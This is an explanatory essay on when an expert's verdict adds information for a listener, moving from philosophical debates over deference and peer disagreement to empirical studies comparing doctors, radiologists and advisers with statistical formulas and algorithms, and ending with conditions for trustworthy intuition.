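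Critics have shown that Feldman's slogan is not a law of probability. Learning that a card from a full pack is black doubles the chance that it is the ace of spades, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26. Learning that it is the ace of spades would prove that it is an ace. But learning that it is black doesn't make an ace more likely, since 2 of the 26 black cards are aces and so are 2 of the 26 red ones. A defender can reply that experts' verdicts are rarely like this. "Black" makes two of the aces more likely and rules out the other two, so the effects cancel, whereas a competent expert's yes reflects the balance of everything she has seen. If, among cases with the same stated reasons, she says yes more often when the claim is true than when it is false, her yes is evidence for the claim even to a listener who can't guess what lies behind it.

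Feldman's slogan that "evidence of evidence is evidence" applies only to evidence the listener has not seen. Once the listener has read all the expert's files, the expert has no further evidence for her verdict to indicate.

### When both have seen everything

In standard probability theory, a rational person gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so she would never need a calculator. Given all the data, she would never need an analyst either, because she would already know exactly how far the data supported each conclusion. Real listeners lack this ability, so P(H | reasons) can mean either the probability that the reasons really support or the probability that a particular listener assigns after reading them. An analyst's verdict may add a great deal to the listener's probability even if it adds nothing to the one the reasons support.

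*Evidentialism and the Problem of Basic Competence* (Kearl, 2023) describes cases in which two people have the same evidence but seem not to be entitled to the same conclusions, merely because one is more competent than the other. A radiologist who sees a hairline fracture on an X-ray can justifiably say that the bone is broken, while a patient who looks at the same X-ray and says the same thing is guessing.

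Suppose a perfect reader could always tell from the plate whether the bone is broken, and that half of all such plates show a break. The radiologist reads 90 percent of plates correctly, whether or not there is a break. The listener looks at the plate himself and sees no break, and then the radiologist says there is one. If their mistakes are independent, he should multiply his odds of a break by her likelihood ratio, which is 0.9/0.1 = 9. The table shows the result for listeners of different ability. The last two columns give the average Brier score over all plates, including those on which the listener and the radiologist agree.

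| Listener's own accuracy | His probability of a break before she speaks | His probability after she speaks | Brier score, alone | Brier score, with her verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 0.250 | 0.090 |
| 60% | 40% | 86% | 0.240 | 0.089 |
| 75% | 25% | 75% | 0.188 | 0.080 |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.090 | 0.055 |
| 99% | 1% | 8% | 0.010 | 0.009 |

A listener who is only guessing should be 90 percent confident in the radiologist's verdict, and her verdicts improve his score by 0.16. One who reads plates as well as she does should be 50 percent confident in her verdict when they disagree, and his score improves by about 0.035. One who is right 99 times in 100 should nearly always keep his own view, and gains almost nothing. The radiologist is equally good in every row of the table, but a better listener makes fewer mistakes for her to correct. If he learned to read plates from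 her and repeats her mistakes, her verdict adds less than the table shows.

The same reasoning applies to the debate over Abbottabad. If the briefings had given everyone the same intelligence, the lead analyst's estimate of 95 percent could add only an analyst's judgement of that intelligence. Michael Morell had long experience of reading such material, so he had less reason to move towards 95 percent than the president, who lacked that experience.

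The fourth row of the table is an instance of what Elga calls the equal weight view. He argues that if a person thinks, before looking at the evidence, that he and a friend are equally likely to be right if they disagree, he should still think so when they do disagree. Suppose two friends judge a long series of horse races without ever learning the official results, and one of them is 70 percent confident of being right each time they differ. After many disagreements he would be almost certain that he was the better judge, which Elga thinks is absurd, since all that had happened was that they had disagreed.

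Elga does allow the details of a disagreement to count. Two friends split the bill for a modest dinner, and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280. Elga thinks the first can trust his own answer, because before doing the calculation he would have expected to be right in any dispute where the other answer struck him as insane.

### Whether the evidence itself should break the tie

Weatherson thinks the equal weight view leaves out the evidence itself. When two equally able people disagree about the same evidence, their judgements may cancel out, but if the evidence really supports one of the two conclusions, the person who drew that conclusion still has a reason to be more confident. Weatherson argues that to reach 50 percent, Elga must assume that a person's judgement screens off the evidence behind it, so that once someone has made up his mind, the evidence gives him no further reason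 for confidence.

The philosopher David Christensen offers a case that tests this. Two diners have split restaurant bills and added a 20 percent tip for years, and they have been right equally often. This time one gets $42 each and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks the first diner should become about equally confident in the two answers. Weatherson supposes that the bill came to $70. Then each half is $35 and the tip on it is $7, so the first diner knows facts that prove the answer is $42, and it would be odd if he had to give up that conclusion.

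Christensen's other example is a hospital doctor who prescribes a drug and then learns from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours. He seems obliged to lose some confidence in the prescription, even if it is right. Weatherson replies that the doctor should check because of his duty of care, and need not doubt the diagnosis. In Weatherson's own example, Helen has been on duty for 12 hours, by which point doctors are usually too cautious. Her patient's symptoms suggest that a drug would probably help, but further tests could rule out conditions in which it would do harm. If her judgement had replaced the medical evidence, she could correct that judgement for the usual excess of caution and prescribe at once, which Weatherson says would be terrible practice.

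The example of Helen is weaker than it looks, because opponents of the argument can use the same explanation. Helen could have more confidence in the drug than the symptoms alone would give her and still owe the patient the tests, since a wrong guess might hurt him.

Weatherson's regress argument is stronger. If a judgement screens off the evidence for it, then a second judgement, based on the first, should screen off the first, and a third should screen off the second, until the person has no evidence left. Weatherson sees no good reason to stop after the first correction. A possible answer is to correct only for errors that the person has some record of. A diner who knows how often he gets his sums wrong can allow for that, and also for worrying too much about his sums, if he knows that he does. He stops when he has no record of any further errors. This answer keeps both the evidence and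 the facts about who is judging it, so it gives up the claim that judgements screen off evidence.

Feldman endorses a principle he calls respecting the evidence. If a person has evidence about whether a body of evidence E supports a claim, his belief in the claim should match what that evidence about E indicates. An analyst's verdict is evidence of this kind. Feldman points out that it sounds strange to assert something and add that you have no idea whether your evidence for it is any good. Weatherson denies that it is odd for a reasonable person to be in this position. He thinks it can be rational to believe something on good evidence even when misleading testimony makes it rational to doubt that the evidence is good.

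That may be the right account of rationality, but it is little help to a listener looking at an X-ray. He can judge what the X-ray supports only by how it looks to him, and he knows how often that misleads him. In deciding how far to trust a radiologist, the facts he can use are his own track record and hers.

### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Some philosophers think a listener who is far less competent than the expert should defer without weighing anything. John Hardwig argued in the 1980s that, because a layman is the expert's inferior on the expert's subject, rationality sometimes consists in "refusing to think for oneself". He held that people must sometimes believe things for which they themselves have no evidence, and that they then rely on experts blindly. The obvious objection is that blind reliance gives no protection against charlatans. Lackey (2018), in *Experts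 and Peer Disagreement*, replies to Hardwig that the layman does have evidence. A person who knows nothing about gunshot residue may know a good deal about the reliability of the forensic scientist explaining it.

Linda Zagzebski develops the case for deference into a theory of authority, which she adapts from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. An authority's word gives what she calls a pre-emptive reason, one that replaces the listener's other reasons instead of joining them. A driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it does not weigh the law against being late. The driver still knows about being late, but it plays no part in the decision. In probability terms the view resembles

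P(H | own reasons, verdict) = P(H | verdict)

which turns the channel view round. There the expert's reasons made her verdict redundant, and here her verdict makes the listener's reasons redundant.

Raz argues for this from track records. Suppose an authority is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the listener on 60, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 42 questions, of which the authority gets 36 right and the listener 6. A listener who gives the authority extra weight might yield on 28 of these and keep his own answer on 14. If he has no skill in choosing which 14, he gives up 12 right answers to gain 2, and scores 80 instead of the 90 he would have scored by always yielding. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which a light flashes green 75 percent of the time and red otherwise. Rats always bet on green and are right 75 percent of the time. People bet on green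 about 75 percent of the time, so they are right on only 62.5 percent of flashes (0.75² + 0.25²).

Lackey has two good replies to the track-record argument. A listener could defer every time because he gives the authority's word so much weight that it always outweighs his own reasons, and he would score 90 without setting any of them aside. He could also do better than 90 by overriding the authority only when he is certain she is wrong. If 2 of her 10 mistakes are as obvious as a $280 share of a modest dinner, he can correct those and score 92. To notice them, he needs the background knowledge that pre-emption requires him to set aside.

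Zagzebski anticipated the worry about outrageous advice. If a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, patients can conclude that he is no authority, because they trust their belief about the pills more than their belief that he is an authority. Lackey answers that comparing the two beliefs is already a way of weighing the doctor's word. She also doubts that the safeguard would work where it matters most. Members of a cult may find their leader's claims sensible because he taught them most of what they would use to judge him. And if two authorities contradict each other, a listener who may not weigh their words has no way to choose between them.

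Elga's second formula shows which part of Zagzebski's view is right. If a doctor has heard all of a patient's symptoms and properly weighed them, the patient should not count the symptoms as evidence in addition to her diagnosis, because the diagnosis already reflects them. His own reasons still matter when they include something she has not heard, as in the example of the seeded clouds, or when they bear on whether she is competent or sober.

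Arnon Keren reaches a similar position by analysing trust. He argues that to trust someone is to accept a reason not to take precautions against their being wrong, so a person who keeps checking an expert's answers against his own evidence does not really trust her. The objection is that people discover misplaced trust by checking. Keren can reply that a listener may examine an expert's credentials before he trusts her and reconsider if he learns something that discredits her. Keren's account of trust is plausible, but it doesn't show that trusting an expert in this way leads to more accurate beliefs than giving her judgement heavy weight.

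Lackey instead treats experts as advisers, whose testimony is always evidence to weigh with other evidence. Her model is the courtroom, where each side may call its own experts and the jury has to evaluate what they say. Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, also criticises Zagzebski's strong notion of authority and argues that only a weaker one suits the courts, or any other setting where people can publicly justify relying on experts.

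The main objection to Lackey is that novices are bad at weighing an expert's word against their own opinions. She herself says an adviser should explain and offer arguments, which invites the listener to bring in the opinions that Raz's argument tells him to leave out. Lackey replies that a listener can weigh his own opinion without giving it much influence. He may know so little that the expert's word almost settles the matter. In the first row of the X-ray table, for example, the listener can only guess, so he weighs his own reading and finds it worthless.

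Another part of Lackey's view fits less well with experts who cannot explain themselves. She describes an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer purely because a competent colleague said so. Matilda has not seen the tests and could not answer questions about them. Lackey thinks that Matilda may know the diagnosis but should not assert it flatly, because an expert has to be able to respond to challenges. This seems right as a standard for how doctors should treat patients, but as a test of whether a verdict is informative it would exclude the chick sexers, whose verdicts were worth having even when they could not explain them.

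### How a novice can choose between experts

To weigh an expert's word, a listener needs some idea of how reliable the expert is, and experts often contradict each other. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the epistemologist Alvin Goldman described an expert as someone with extensive knowledge of a field and the skill to apply it to new questions. A novice cannot check either directly, so Goldman listed five kinds of indirect evidence: the arguments the rival experts give, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, the interests that might bias them, and their track records.

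Arguments are the hardest of these for a novice to use, because he may be unable to follow the premises and can then only observe which expert answers every objection and which falls silent. Lackey puts more faith in such signs. She says that even a listener who can't tell who is right can tell who explains the dispute clearly and who listens to his concerns. But a fluent expert may just have had more practice at explaining. Lackey also requires an adviser to be reliable, and a pleasant manner is poor evidence of reliability.

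A listener's choice of expert can also carry forward the listener's own mistakes. Elga gives the example of Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. Elga thinks Ann can reasonably regard Beth as less likely to be right, because they have discussed several related questions and Ann thinks Beth got most of them wrong. If Ann set those questions aside too because Beth disputes her answers, Elga argues, she would lose so much of her outlook that she would have no settled opinion of Beth left. People who judge advisers this way give most weight to those who already agree with them on related matters, though Elga denies that this justifies ignoring opposing arguments.

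A record of past answers avoids this trap if someone outside the dispute can settle whether they were correct. In Goldman's example, a novice cannot check an astronomer's calculation that an eclipse will occur in a certain place on a certain date, but anyone there on that date can see whether she was right. After a few correct predictions, he has good reason to trust her next one, though he understands astronomy no better than before. The philosopher Sarah McGrath points out that moral questions offer no such independent check. Experts can still help there with what Goldman calls secondary questions, as distinct from primary ones. An ethicist may know the arguments about abortion, and who has answered whom, even if nobody can show that her own conclusion is correct. A listener can then trust her account of the debate without having comparable reason to adopt her verdict.

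## Testing whether experts add information when outcomes are known

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting how people will turn out. In clinical prediction, a psychologist or other professional studies the case and forms an opinion. In statistical prediction, a clerk puts a few facts about the case into a fixed formula. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both methods on the same people, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the professionals. Later studies mostly found the same. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine et al., 2024) quotes Meehl's remark, made three decades after his comparison, that no controversy in social science had produced such varied studies "coming out so uniformly in the same direction".

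These comparisons measure which method is more accurate, not whether the professional's verdict contains information that the formula lacks. An expert who is less accurate than a formula can still improve its predictions. For example, a weather forecaster working in a basement with good charts may be far more accurate than the caretaker upstairs, but the caretaker can see that it has started to rain and tell her.

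### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

Lewis Goldberg showed in 1970 that a formula can outperform experts even if researchers build it without using any outcomes. He studied clinical psychologists who had read patients' personality-test profiles and judged whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, he found the weighted sum of test scores that best reproduced that psychologist's judgements, a technique psychologists call bootstrapping. The formula usually diagnosed the patients more accurately than the psychologist did. Robyn Dawes got a similar result for graduate admissions decisions, and Colin Camerer later examined when such models succeed.

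Replacing experts with a formula fitted to their own judgements works because people are inconsistent. A psychologist who sees the same profile on two different days may give two different answers, while a formula always gives the same one. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) cites research on judges in Louisiana who gave juveniles longer sentences after the state university's football team had unexpectedly lost. A formula fitted to those judges' sentences, using only the facts of each case, would give the same sentence whatever the football result.

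But the formula would also leave out anything useful that the judges noticed and nobody recorded. Bootstrapping discards whatever part of the verdict the inputs cannot explain, whether it is noise or knowledge. A model of a judge can therefore beat the judge even when the discarded part contains information.

Psychologists separate noise from knowledge with an equation based on Egon Brunswik's lens model. It applies to a judge who predicts a series of outcomes from a set of cues, meaning recorded facts such as test scores:

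r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1−Rₑ²)·√(1−Rₛ²)

Every letter stands for a correlation.

- r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the outcomes, which measures the judge's accuracy.
- Rₑ is the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear formula for predicting them from the cues. It measures how predictable the outcomes are.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the best linear formula for predicting those verdicts from the same cues. It measures how consistently the judge uses the cues.
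- G is the correlation between the predictions of these two formulas. It is high if the judge gives the cues roughly the weights they deserve.
- C is the correlation between the errors of the two formulas, that is, between the part of the outcomes and the part of the verdicts that the cues leave unexplained.

C is positive if, when the judge goes higher than the cues suggest, the outcome also tends to be higher than the cues suggest. The judge may know something that is not among the cues, or may combine the cues in a way no weighted sum can copy, for instance by treating a symptom as dangerous only when a second symptom accompanies it. If the judge combines cues this way, a more flexible formula could do the same without any new data.

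Suppose that Rₑ and Rₛ are both 0.8, G is 0.9 and C is 0.2. The judge's accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.648. The model of the judge omits the leftover part of the judge's judgements, but it is more accurate, at G·Rₑ = 0.72, because it is perfectly consistent. The best linear formula for the outcomes is the most accurate of the three, at 0.80.

The judge's leftover can be added to the best linear formula as one more cue. Because the leftover does not correlate with the other cues, its contribution adds directly to the squared correlation, which becomes Rₑ² + C²(1−Rₑ²) = 0.64 + 0.04 × 0.36 = 0.6544. The correlation therefore rises from 0.80 to 0.809, so the judge improves the formula even though the judge is the least accurate of the three and the formula the most accurate. If C is 0.5, the correlation rises to 0.854. The table gives each method's correlation with the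 outcomes. The equal-weights column is for the average of the formula and the judge after both are put on the same scale.

| C | Judge | Model of the judge | Best linear formula | Formula and judge, equal weights | Formula and the judge's leftover, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.576 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.742 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.648 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.781 | 0.809 |
| 0.5 | 0.756 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.839 | 0.854 |

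In this example, the judge beats the model of the judge only if C is above 0.4. A judge with a C of 0.3 would lose Goldberg's comparison but still add information.

Real values of C are usually much lower. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered results for 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, against 0.64 for the models of the judges, and the average C was only 0.05. (The version they published a year later, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.)

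The average of 0.05 probably understates what experts know in practice. Many of the papers reported laboratory experiments and gave no value for C, and Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero for these. They considered this reasonable because the experimenters had generated the outcomes from the cues and random noise, which left nothing else for a judge to know. In tasks where the judges had to find or assess the cues themselves, the average C was 0.13, against 0.03 where the experimenter supplied them. Even so, a C of 0.13 would raise the best formula in the example only from 0.80 to 0.804. Each figure is also an average over all the judges in a task, so a few of them could have known much more than the rest.

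### Broken legs and adjusted forecasts

Meehl himself described a case where an expert should overrule a formula. Suppose an equation gives a professor a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Nobody would stick to the equation, because broken legs are too rare to be included in a formula about cinema visits, but a person who hears of one knows immediately that the professor is unlikely to go.

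Experts may see too many cases as exceptions like the broken leg. If a formula's yes-or-no predictions are right 90 percent of the time, overruling it improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert picks out, which is more than five times its usual error rate. A professor's broken leg easily meets that standard, but a vague feeling that the professor is different may not.

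Business forecasting offers evidence that some people's adjustments improve forecasts. *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990), by the marketing researchers Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch, compares simple statistical models with managers' forecasts in five business settings. Blattberg and Hoch separated the managers' intuition from what the models already covered. In all five settings, combining model and manager beat using either one alone. The combination raised the squared correlation by an average of 0.09 over the better of the two, and they checked this on data they had not used to fit the weights. The last row of the table above shows the same gain, from 0.64 to 0.73, when C is 0.5.

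Blattberg and Hoch also assessed a rule that needs no fitting, which gives the model's prediction and the manager's equal weight. In the table's example, equal weights would lower the best formula from 0.80 to 0.781 when C is 0.2, because they give too much weight to the judge's noise, and the rule helps only if C is above about 0.3. It is more attractive when the model is mediocre. Their models were simple, so part of the managers' advantage may have come from making better use of facts already in the database.

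*Man vs. Model?* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, makes a more direct comparison between forecasts that economists had adjusted by hand and the unadjusted output of the same models. The adjustments improved accuracy more often than not, though with significant exceptions. An economist may know that a strike has begun before it appears in the model's data, which would be a broken leg in Meehl's sense.

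### Swapping the doctors' decisions

The lens model equation depends on linear formulas, so a positive C may mean only that the formula was too simple. Alur and colleagues devised a test, ExpertTest, that avoids this problem. It finds cases with identical recorded data, which any algorithm using those data, however sophisticated, has to treat alike. An expert who can still tell such cases apart must be using information that those data don't contain.

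They applied it to emergency room patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Doctors have to decide quickly whether to admit these patients or send them home. Many hospitals use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which turns nine facts about the patient into a number from 0 to 23, including blood pressure, pulse, haemoglobin, and whether the patient has fainted or has liver disease. The score leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and which a doctor can ask about.

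The data covered 3,617 patients at three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018. Alur and colleagues counted an outcome as bad if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days. About 42 percent of patients had a bad outcome. The table compares the doctors with simple rules that admit everyone above a certain score.

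| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Bad outcomes admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score looks better than the doctors on most of these lines, but the comparison is a little unfair. Doctors who think it is much worse to send home a patient who is bleeding badly than to admit one unnecessarily will deliberately make many "incorrect" admissions. The rule with the most correct decisions would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients who went on to have a bad outcome. Among the rules that caught 99 percent of bad outcomes, the doctors were slightly ahead.

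None of this settles whether the doctors knew anything that the nine facts did not contain. The test for that has four steps.

1. Pair each patient with another who has the same nine values, or the closest available, and use nobody twice.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two patients' admission decisions and leave their outcomes as they were.
3. Count the errors in the resulting set of decisions, and repeat the coin tosses until there are 1,000 such sets.
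4. Work out how often a shuffled set has as few errors as the real one. If this almost never happens, conclude that the doctors were using information beyond the nine facts.

Suppose doctors admit one of two patients with identical records, and one of the two will bleed badly. If the doctors' decisions depend only on the records and chance, then over many such pairs, swapping which patient is admitted is as likely to help as to harm. If the doctors have noticed something outside the records about the patient who will bleed, they will admit that patient more often than not, and swapping will usually do harm. Such harm is evidence that the doctors' decisions contain information about outcomes that the records lack.

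Alur and colleagues could form 1,000 pairs of patients with exactly matching values. In 956 pairs, swapping the two patients' decisions didn't change the number of errors, because the patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. In the other 44 pairs, a swap added errors in 42 and removed them in 2. A fair coin tossed 44 times would land heads at least 42 times in about one of every 18 billion attempts. None of the 1,000 shuffled sets of decisions did as well as the real decisions.

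The result is strong evidence that the decisions and the outcomes were connected in a way that the nine facts cannot explain, but the connection may not come from insight. Admission might have produced some of the outcomes it seemed to predict, because a patient in hospital can receive urgent treatment that an identical patient at home cannot, and the researchers counted such treatment as a bad outcome. Alur and colleagues reply that a different doctor, a specialist, usually decided on the treatment, and that patients wrongly sent home would tend to return within 30 days. These points reduce the problem but don't remove it, and the researchers list effects of decisions on outcomes among the limits of their test.

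### From detecting information to using it

Pairs of cases with identical records become scarce as the records grow more detailed. In their reanalysis of the same hospital data, Alur and colleagues found that 2,893 of the patients fell into 669 groups with identical values, most with only a handful of members. No two chest X-rays are identical. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) therefore relaxes the requirement, requiring only that cases look alike to a chosen class of algorithms.

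The analyst first picks the class, for instance all decision trees up to a certain size. The next step is to sort the cases into groups within which no algorithm f in the class is of much use, so that

|Cov(f(X), Y | group)| ≤ α

Here X is the recorded data, Y the outcome, Ŷ the expert's verdict and α a small number. Cov is the covariance, which is a correlation before scaling. Within each group, the analyst then predicts Y from Ŷ alone. This prediction has a lower average squared error than every algorithm in the class, by at least 4·Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α.

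Suppose that half the patients in a group have a disease, that the algorithms cannot tell the sick from the healthy, and that a doctor is right about 80 percent of each. The covariance between verdict and outcome is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the guaranteed reduction in average squared error is 4 × 0.15² = 0.09. This matches a direct calculation, in which giving everyone a 50 percent chance produces an average squared error of 0.25 and giving 80 or 20 percent according to the doctor's verdict produces 0.16. If the doctor's verdicts are unrelated to the outcome in another group, the covariance there is zero and the method gives them no weight.

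Alur and colleagues applied the method to the patients with bleeding, sorting them into seven groups that small decision trees could not divide any further. The doctors' decisions still carried information within the groups. Adding the decisions lowered the Brier score, the average squared error, from 0.1442 to 0.1362 on 724 patients held back for checking. This improvement of less than 6 percent was not statistically significant.

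The doctors almost certainly had information that the score lacked, but it added little on average. They admitted six patients out of seven, so an admission conveyed very little information. A yes-or-no decision also leaves out most of what a doctor thinks. Stated probabilities might have added more, but the hospitals recorded only whether the doctors admitted each patient.

The doctors' information was more useful when the researchers could choose which patients to use it for. One policy used the doctors' decisions for one of the seven groups and automated the other 86 percent of decisions. It caught 97.4 percent of the bad outcomes, compared with 99.7 percent for the doctors, and admitted 53.6 percent of the patients who did not need a bed, compared with 77.0 percent for the doctors. Alur and colleagues warn that this policy may be unsuitable for real hospitals, because under the guidelines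 automatic rules should catch at least 99 percent of bad outcomes.

In their chest X-ray study, Alur, Raghavan and Shah used 500 images that eight leading algorithms and three radiologists had checked for a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms were about equally accurate. But all eight algorithms detected a collapsed lung in 148 images (29.6 percent), and some of these patients had normal lungs. The three radiologists correctly cleared 43, 48 and 19 percent of the patients with normal lungs, but also missed some real cases. On these 148 images, every radiologist's answers correlated better with the truth than any algorithm's did.

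That measure makes the radiologists look better, since an algorithm that gives the same answer every time has a correlation of zero by definition. The reported rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung. Diagnosing one in every patient would therefore have been right 106 times, while the radiologists were right 107, 97 and 107 times.

Their verdicts still helped to estimate the probability of a collapsed lung. A patient in this group had a 72 percent chance of one before anyone asked a radiologist. The chance rose to 79 percent if the first radiologist said yes and fell to 49 percent if she said no. A hospital could use that difference to decide who needs another scan, even though the verdict would rarely change the best guess about whether a patient had a collapsed lung.

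These radiologists saw only the X-ray and could not talk to the patient, so whatever they added came from reading the image differently from the eight algorithms. But the researchers took the majority vote of five other radiologists as the truth. Those five may share habits with the three being tested, so some of what looks like skill could be radiologists agreeing with each other.

### When the expert is trying to change the outcome

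A college adviser is supposed to affect whether a student does well, whereas a radiologist's opinion does not cause a lung to collapse. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted the swap test to an advising programme at Georgia State University. Software flags students who may be in trouble, and advisers then talk to them and choose among 20 standard interventions. A randomised trial had found that the programme as a whole raised graduation rates after six years, but it did not show whether the advisers' own judgement had contributed.

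Schechtman and colleagues paired students with similar records and swapped the advisers' actions instead of their predictions. They looked for both positive and negative correlations between actions and outcomes. A good doctor's prediction of bleeding should correlate positively with bleeding, but good advice may correlate with poor grades if advisers give it to struggling students.

Five of the 20 interventions had a statistically significant association with student outcomes. Working on a degree plan was associated with high grades, and recommending a timetable was associated with returning the next term. Correcting a timetable, warning about slow progress and asking the student to make an appointment were all associated with lower grades. These five types made up 67 percent of everything the advisers did, a share that Schechtman and colleagues describe as potentially "expertly targeted".

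The figure is easy to misread because it counts every use of an intervention whose type passed the test, including timetable recommendations that advisers gave to nearly everybody. The researchers also matched students on what the university knew when they enrolled, such as school grades and test scores, so an adviser who only reacted to last term's results could have passed the test. Software could have used those results too, since they were in the university's records.

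A deeper obstacle is that no amount of data on records, actions and outcomes can establish that an action was "expertly targeted", as Schechtman and colleagues prove. They use the term for an action that helps the student, that the adviser chose because of something outside the recorded data, and that helps more because of that unrecorded factor. For example, if students who receive a recommended timetable are more likely to return, the advisers may be recognising whom a timetable would help, or students who have already decided to return may be coming in to ask for one, and both explanations can produce exactly the same data.

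The researchers therefore read the advisers' notes and found some support for each explanation. Students often came in to ask about next term's courses. But one adviser had scheduled a student's classes close together because a health condition made walking difficult, a detail that might come up in conversation but would seldom reach a database. By far the most common reason for asking a student to make an appointment was that the student had not made one or had missed one. That may well have been useful information, but a computer could keep track of missed appointments.

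### Facts, judgement and sample size

The missed appointments show how much these results depend on the data the algorithm receives. If the hospitals added blood thinner use to the nine facts in the bleeding score, some of the 42 pairs in which the doctors chose correctly would no longer match, and the doctors' advantage might shrink or vanish. The doctors would know as much as before, but their knowledge would now be part of the available data instead of residual information.

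Even a clear result on the swap test doesn't show what kind of expert has passed. The doctors may have asked a question whose answer nobody had recorded, which would make them database experts. Or they may have recognised from a patient's colour or manner that something was wrong, without being able to say what. The difference matters because a hospital could record the answer to the question much more easily than the impression.

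The test also misses one kind of skill when the pairs are exact. A doctor who interprets the nine facts better than any algorithm, but uses nothing else, has no basis for treating two identical records differently, so swapping her decisions between them would not systematically reduce their accuracy. To detect this skill, researchers have to pair patients by the algorithm's answer instead of its inputs. When Alur and colleagues grouped the patients by their bleeding score, the doctors' decisions were informative at most values of the score. But patients with the same score can have different records, so the doctors could have either interpreted the records better than the score did or known something the records left out. The X-ray study could rule out the second explanation only because its organisers controlled what the radiologists saw.

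The test requires many cases because most pairs contribute nothing. Alur and colleagues repeated their test with fewer pairs, and the evidence weakened quickly.

| Pairs of patients | Swaps that added errors | Swaps that removed errors | Share of shuffled sets that did as well as the doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | under 0.1% |

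With 100 pairs instead of 1,000, the doctors' advantage would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, even though they would have known just as much. An expert who has fewer than 200 comparable cases with known outcomes in a whole career could have a real advantage of this size and be unable to prove it.

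## When unexplained judgement can be trusted

When an expert's record is too short to test, a listener can still check whether the expert has had a chance to become good at the task. Chick sexers judge hundreds of birds an hour and lose money on their mistakes. Someone who claims to sense which countries will be at war in twenty years has had no comparable practice, however long she has worked in foreign affairs.

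### How recognition develops

The program that learned to sex chicks could adjust its weights only because every bird was labelled with its sex. People learning to recognise a situation also need to find out how earlier ones turned out, though their brains may not do the same calculation. After enough cases, a new one reminds them of similar ones and of what happened next or what worked. They may notice only the answer, as a child can tell a dog from a cat without being able to say how.

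Herbert Simon, who studied decision-making, held that expert intuition was "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". He and William Chase estimated that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, and strong players need about ten years of serious play to learn them. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein both accept Simon's definition, although their early work had given them opposite attitudes to experts.

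In the 1980s, Klein studied firefighting commanders. Most considered only one option when short of time, though he and his colleagues had expected them to compare two. A plan came to mind because the fire resembled earlier ones, the commander imagined carrying it out, and he changed or dropped it only if he foresaw trouble. Researchers in the same tradition later studied nurses who could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests turned positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. By asking about particular incidents, the researchers compiled a list of the nurses' cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers turned them into a training programme.

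These studies show more about how experts decide than about how often they are right. Researchers in Klein's field usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues. Kahneman and Klein also do not report how many healthy infants the nurses suspected of infection.

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army in 1955, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training by interviewing them and watching them in field tests. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how they would do in combat. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate. He called this the illusion of validity.

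### Regularity and feedback

Kahneman and Klein agreed that skilled intuition needs two conditions. The environment must be regular, with stable relationships between what the expert can observe and what happens later. The expert must also have had enough practice to learn those relationships, with quick and clear feedback. For the learning program, the measurements would have to carry information about a bird's sex, and the labels would have to arrive often enough to learn from.

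A burning building probably gives signs that it is about to collapse, and an experienced commander may have learned to recognise them. A share is different, because any public sign that its price will rise should already have raised the price. Signs don't have to be certain to be learnable, though. Poker players can learn to recognise a good bet, even though good bets often lose.

The amount of feedback matters because an overconfident expert can look accurate by luck over a few forecasts. Suppose she gives a 90 percent chance to events that happen 75 percent of the time. After ten such forecasts, there is a 24 percent chance that at least nine of the events have happened, which would give her no reason to change. After 100 forecasts, the chance that at least 90 of the events have happened is below one in a thousand. Someone who forecasts tomorrow's weather can collect 100 results within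 months, but an expert who makes five forecasts a year about events ten years away would need 30 years.

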